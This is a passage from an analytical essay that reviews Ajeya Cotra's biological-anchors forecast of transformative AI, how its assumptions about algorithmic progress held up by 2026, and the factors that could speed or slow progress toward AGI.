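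Training a network that needed days, weeks or months for each try would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected budgets to grow to $1 trillion or more. To fit a $1 trillion budget, the cost would still have to fall by a factor of a million. Reaching that by 2055 would take 20 halvings, or one about every 20 months.

Overall, Cotra estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Karnofsky was mainly interested in AI that could automate everything people do to advance science and technology. Such a system could work through a computer and would not have to learn as a child does or contain anything like a real neuron.

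On Cotra's scale, a large model from before 2020 was about the size of a honeybee's brain, so calling AI insect-sized was roughly accurate in 2019. This was out of date by 2020, when GPT-3 appeared. GPT-3 was a little smaller than a mouse's brain and would have to be 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the human range.

### What the forecast got wrong

In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that Cotra's forecast had been close on how fast spending would grow and computing would get cheaper. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, the yearly reduction in the computation needed to train a model of a given ability.

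The review relies on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who used Epoch AI data to check Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Cotra and Davidson both expected "effective" computing, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. The amount of computation companies used grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, as much as the forecasters had expected from chips and algorithms together. Algorithms also became about three times as efficient each year, while the forecasters had expected 1.3 times. Their underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale.

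Cotra had taken her figure mainly from a study of image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that by 2019, networks needed about 44 times less computation to match AlexNet's 2012 performance, a halving every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because nobody could yet test improvements on it directly. But according to the review, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, but the companies were working on the hardest tasks their models could do.

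To see how much this matters in a simplified calculation, suppose that the network runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and needs 10¹⁵ tries, a number chosen only for illustration. Effective computing starts at 10²³ FLOP in 2020, which is GPT-3's total rounded down to a power of ten, and then grows at a constant rate.

| Length of each try | Effective FLOP needed | Date at 3.6 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
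|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| About 3 hours | 10³⁵ | 2042 | 2032 |
| About 4 months | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |

Making each try ten million times as long delays the result by 13 years at the slower rate and seven at the faster one. If each try lasts at least three hours, the error in the growth rate changes the date by at least ten years. Cotra's dates were later, partly because she expected spending growth to slow and gave some weight to much larger totals.

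When Crox put the measured growth into Davidson's model, it predicted AGI in 2030. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a success for the method, because correcting one or two inputs gives a date that many people in the field now find plausible. But AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet say whether 2030 is a better forecast than 2055. Crox checked how quickly effective computing grew, but the forecast also depends on how much of it AGI needs, which no one has been able to check. Astral Codex Ten supports Cotra's totals for that amount by saying they fit how far AI "subjectively feels like it still has to go".

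Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this early and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later pointed out that she had used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. Ranges would have made the forecast less confident. With single values, Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many people now expect.

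### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought nobody could calculate the date of AGI from the brain's computing power, because a machine that works in a completely different way may need far more or far less. He also expected someone to discover a new approach to AI that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. Similarly, a chart of gradual improvement would not have shown why people could build aeroplanes in 1920 but not in 1900.

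The first part of the objection is right in principle, but fast growth in effective computing weakens it. If a machine needs 1,000 times as much computing as Cotra thought, it arrives about three years later if effective computing grows 10.7 times a year, and between five and six years later if it grows 3.6 times a year. The objection is much more serious if present methods can't produce AGI with any affordable amount of computing, because faster growth would then not help.

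Astral Codex Ten argues that no new approach had appeared by early 2026. It identifies only two clear breaks in the trends. Around 2010, the computation used in training began to grow much faster, a change Cotra already knew about. Around 2024, companies began to let models do much more computation while answering, and the length of the tasks they could complete started to rise faster. According to the newsletter, this was important but too small to count as the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant.

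Yudkowsky also argued that AGI would probably come before the 2050s even if existing methods would take that long, because researchers would have decades to find a better one. Existing methods have improved faster than Cotra expected, so this argument has held up well so far, though researchers could look for a better method for decades and fail.

### If growth continues

By the simplified calculation, AI has covered about half the distance on a logarithmic scale. If each try lasts about three hours, the network needs 10³⁵ effective FLOP, which is twelve powers of ten above the starting point of 10²³. Grok 4's training in 2025 used about 5,000 times as much computation as that starting point. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2025, they added another factor of 240. The combined increase is about 1.2 million times, or six of the twelve powers of ten. If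 effective computation grows 10.7 times a year, the other six would take just under six years.

This is an argument about inputs, but models have also become able to do longer tasks. The research organisation METR measures task length by how long a skilled person takes, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Astral Codex Ten, that length had grown from seconds to hours by early 2026 and would soon reach a day. In May, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about the longest its tests can measure reliably.

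According to the newsletter, AGI probably won't need to handle single tasks that take years, because people can usually divide such projects into shorter ones. For example, someone who stays at an AI company for less than a year can still do valuable work. But a 50% success rate is a low standard, because a model that completes each stage of a ten-stage project with 50% probability will complete the whole project about once in 1,000 attempts, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes.

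Progress could also speed up if AI does more of the research that improves AI. In 2023 Davidson added this possibility to Cotra's model, and the median date moved from 2053 to 2043. Karnofsky expected that even AI well short of human level might earn enough money, or make computing cheap enough, to make the final step happen sooner. According to the review, this kind of self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect by early 2026, so the fast growth up to then can be explained without it.

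How much AI speeds up research depends heavily on the work it can't do, and the gain can stay modest until AI does nearly all of the work. If AI did a quarter of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33, times as fast. If AI did 90%, research would go ten times as fast.

If AI does all the research, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose that each doubling in the efficiency of algorithms lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it arrives in three-quarters of the time, and progress accelerates. If each takes three times as much research, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows.

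More researchers also need more computing power for their experiments. In 1998, Moravec discussed the trade-off between the number of researchers and the computing power each one has with the economist Robin Hanson. He imagined 1,000 researchers, each with a computer that doubles in power every year and will be fast enough for human-level AI after 20 years. If their funders kept only ten of them and gave each a computer 100 times as powerful, the hardware would be ready after about 14 years. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries, because discoveries depend partly on luck and so take many attempts. AIs doing research might make those attempts, but they would have to share the available chips.

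### What could slow it down

Money is the most predictable limit. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion, the computation used grows by a factor of 3.6 each year, and the price of computing halves every two years. The cost then grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year, reaching roughly $100 billion after five years and $11 trillion after ten, which is more than a third of what the American economy produces in a year. Unless AI itself makes the economy much bigger, companies can't keep up this growth for another decade.

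If spending stopped growing but algorithms still became three times as efficient every year, effective computing would grow by a factor of about 4.2 a year. The remaining six powers of ten would take almost ten years instead of six. If algorithmic progress also slowed to the factor of 1.3 a year that Cotra expected, they would take about 23 years, and the date would be close to 2050 again. The first slowdown could easily cause the second, since researchers need computing power to test new ideas.

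Nostalgebraist made the related criticism that Cotra's forecast assumes computing will keep getting cheaper for as long as necessary. If it does, even a very wasteful method will eventually become affordable. Astral Codex Ten replies that AI seems on course to reach AGI before that trend ends. The reply is reasonable if AGI comes around 2030, but much weaker if it takes another 20 years.

Lack of knowledge could limit progress too. Moravec thought AI had made little progress between 1960 and 1990 because researchers' computers stayed at about 1 MIPS. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, replied that Moravec had drawn his examples of later progress from fields everyone knew needed fast computers, such as chess and speech recognition. Other researchers had avoided those fields and worked on problems that they thought depended on how much a program knew, where faster machines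 would not necessarily help.

Both men seem to have been partly right. Language models needed an enormous amount of knowledge, but they could get it from existing text once computers were fast enough to process it. There is no comparable record of how people lift a patient or repair a leaking roof. Written accounts of how companies make difficult decisions are also incomplete, because people rarely write down everything they considered.

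Karnofsky raises a version of this problem for Cotra's method, which assumes that anyone who can pay for the computation can also arrange for the network to practise the task. A company can check millions of computer programs automatically, but it may have to wait years to learn whether a scientific project was worth doing. Unless someone finds a good substitute for practice with such slow feedback, more chips won't help much.

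The most general argument for slow progress is that current AI only recognises patterns, and that real understanding requires something fundamentally new. Karnofsky doubts that pattern recognition and understanding are clearly different, since people's own understanding often breaks down in unfamiliar situations. He is also unimpressed by the record of critics who make this argument, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who criticised GPT-3. He thinks they have not described real reasoning precisely enough to predict which tasks will be hard for machines.

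That is a fair criticism of their predictions, but it doesn't show that present methods will be enough. Karnofsky's better reply is that a missing idea delays AGI only for as long as it takes researchers to find it. As AI becomes more profitable, more people will look for such ideas. Nobody knows how long they will need, which is the main reason to assign some probability to dates far beyond the 2030s.

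According to Astral Codex Ten, most people who follow the subject now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Later dates come mainly from people who think present methods won't lead to AGI. This is the newsletter's description of the discussion rather than a survey result. It goes too far in calling a date in the 2050s implausible, because two ordinary changes, slower growth in spending and slower progress in algorithms, would be enough to delay the date in its own favoured calculation to about 2050.

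### Learning and physical skill

The growth figures are much weaker evidence about whether machines will learn as people do. More efficient algorithms have reduced the computation needed for training, but that doesn't necessarily mean they need less data. Cotra's method assumes that machines can make up for slow learning with a huge number of tries, so it doesn't require them to learn as quickly as people do.

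In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He expects this to take new ideas, so his estimate can't rest on a trend as Cotra's does. Someone with no idea how to solve the problem might choose a much wider range.

Physical skill has the worst record of missed forecasts, and Moravec's plan may help explain why. He expected sales of each generation of robots to pay for the next. Better vacuum cleaners would lead to machines with arms that could dust and pick things up, and then to general household robots. But in 2008 only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were at work worldwide, and many of the companies that made them were struggling or had closed. Language models could improve without this cycle because their training text already existed.

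A robot also has to be reliable in ways that a chatbot doesn't. A person can ignore a bad paragraph and ask for another, but a robot that falls downstairs may hurt someone. Progress could be quick once one robot learns to handle most homes, since others can copy its training, but the forecasts so far are not a good guide to when that will happen.

### Copying the brain

None of the forecasts in the first table requires a machine to reproduce what happens inside a brain. The hardware for a fairly detailed copy may exist long before the information needed to build it. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a brain's electrical activity would take 10²² FLOP/s, only about 14 times the theoretical peak of the data centre in New Carlisle. If the most powerful sites double in speed every year, one could reach that speed in about four years, though it might still lack enough memory.

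Mapping a human brain and recording its activity are much further behind, and more computing power would help with only part of that work, such as tracing neurons through the images.
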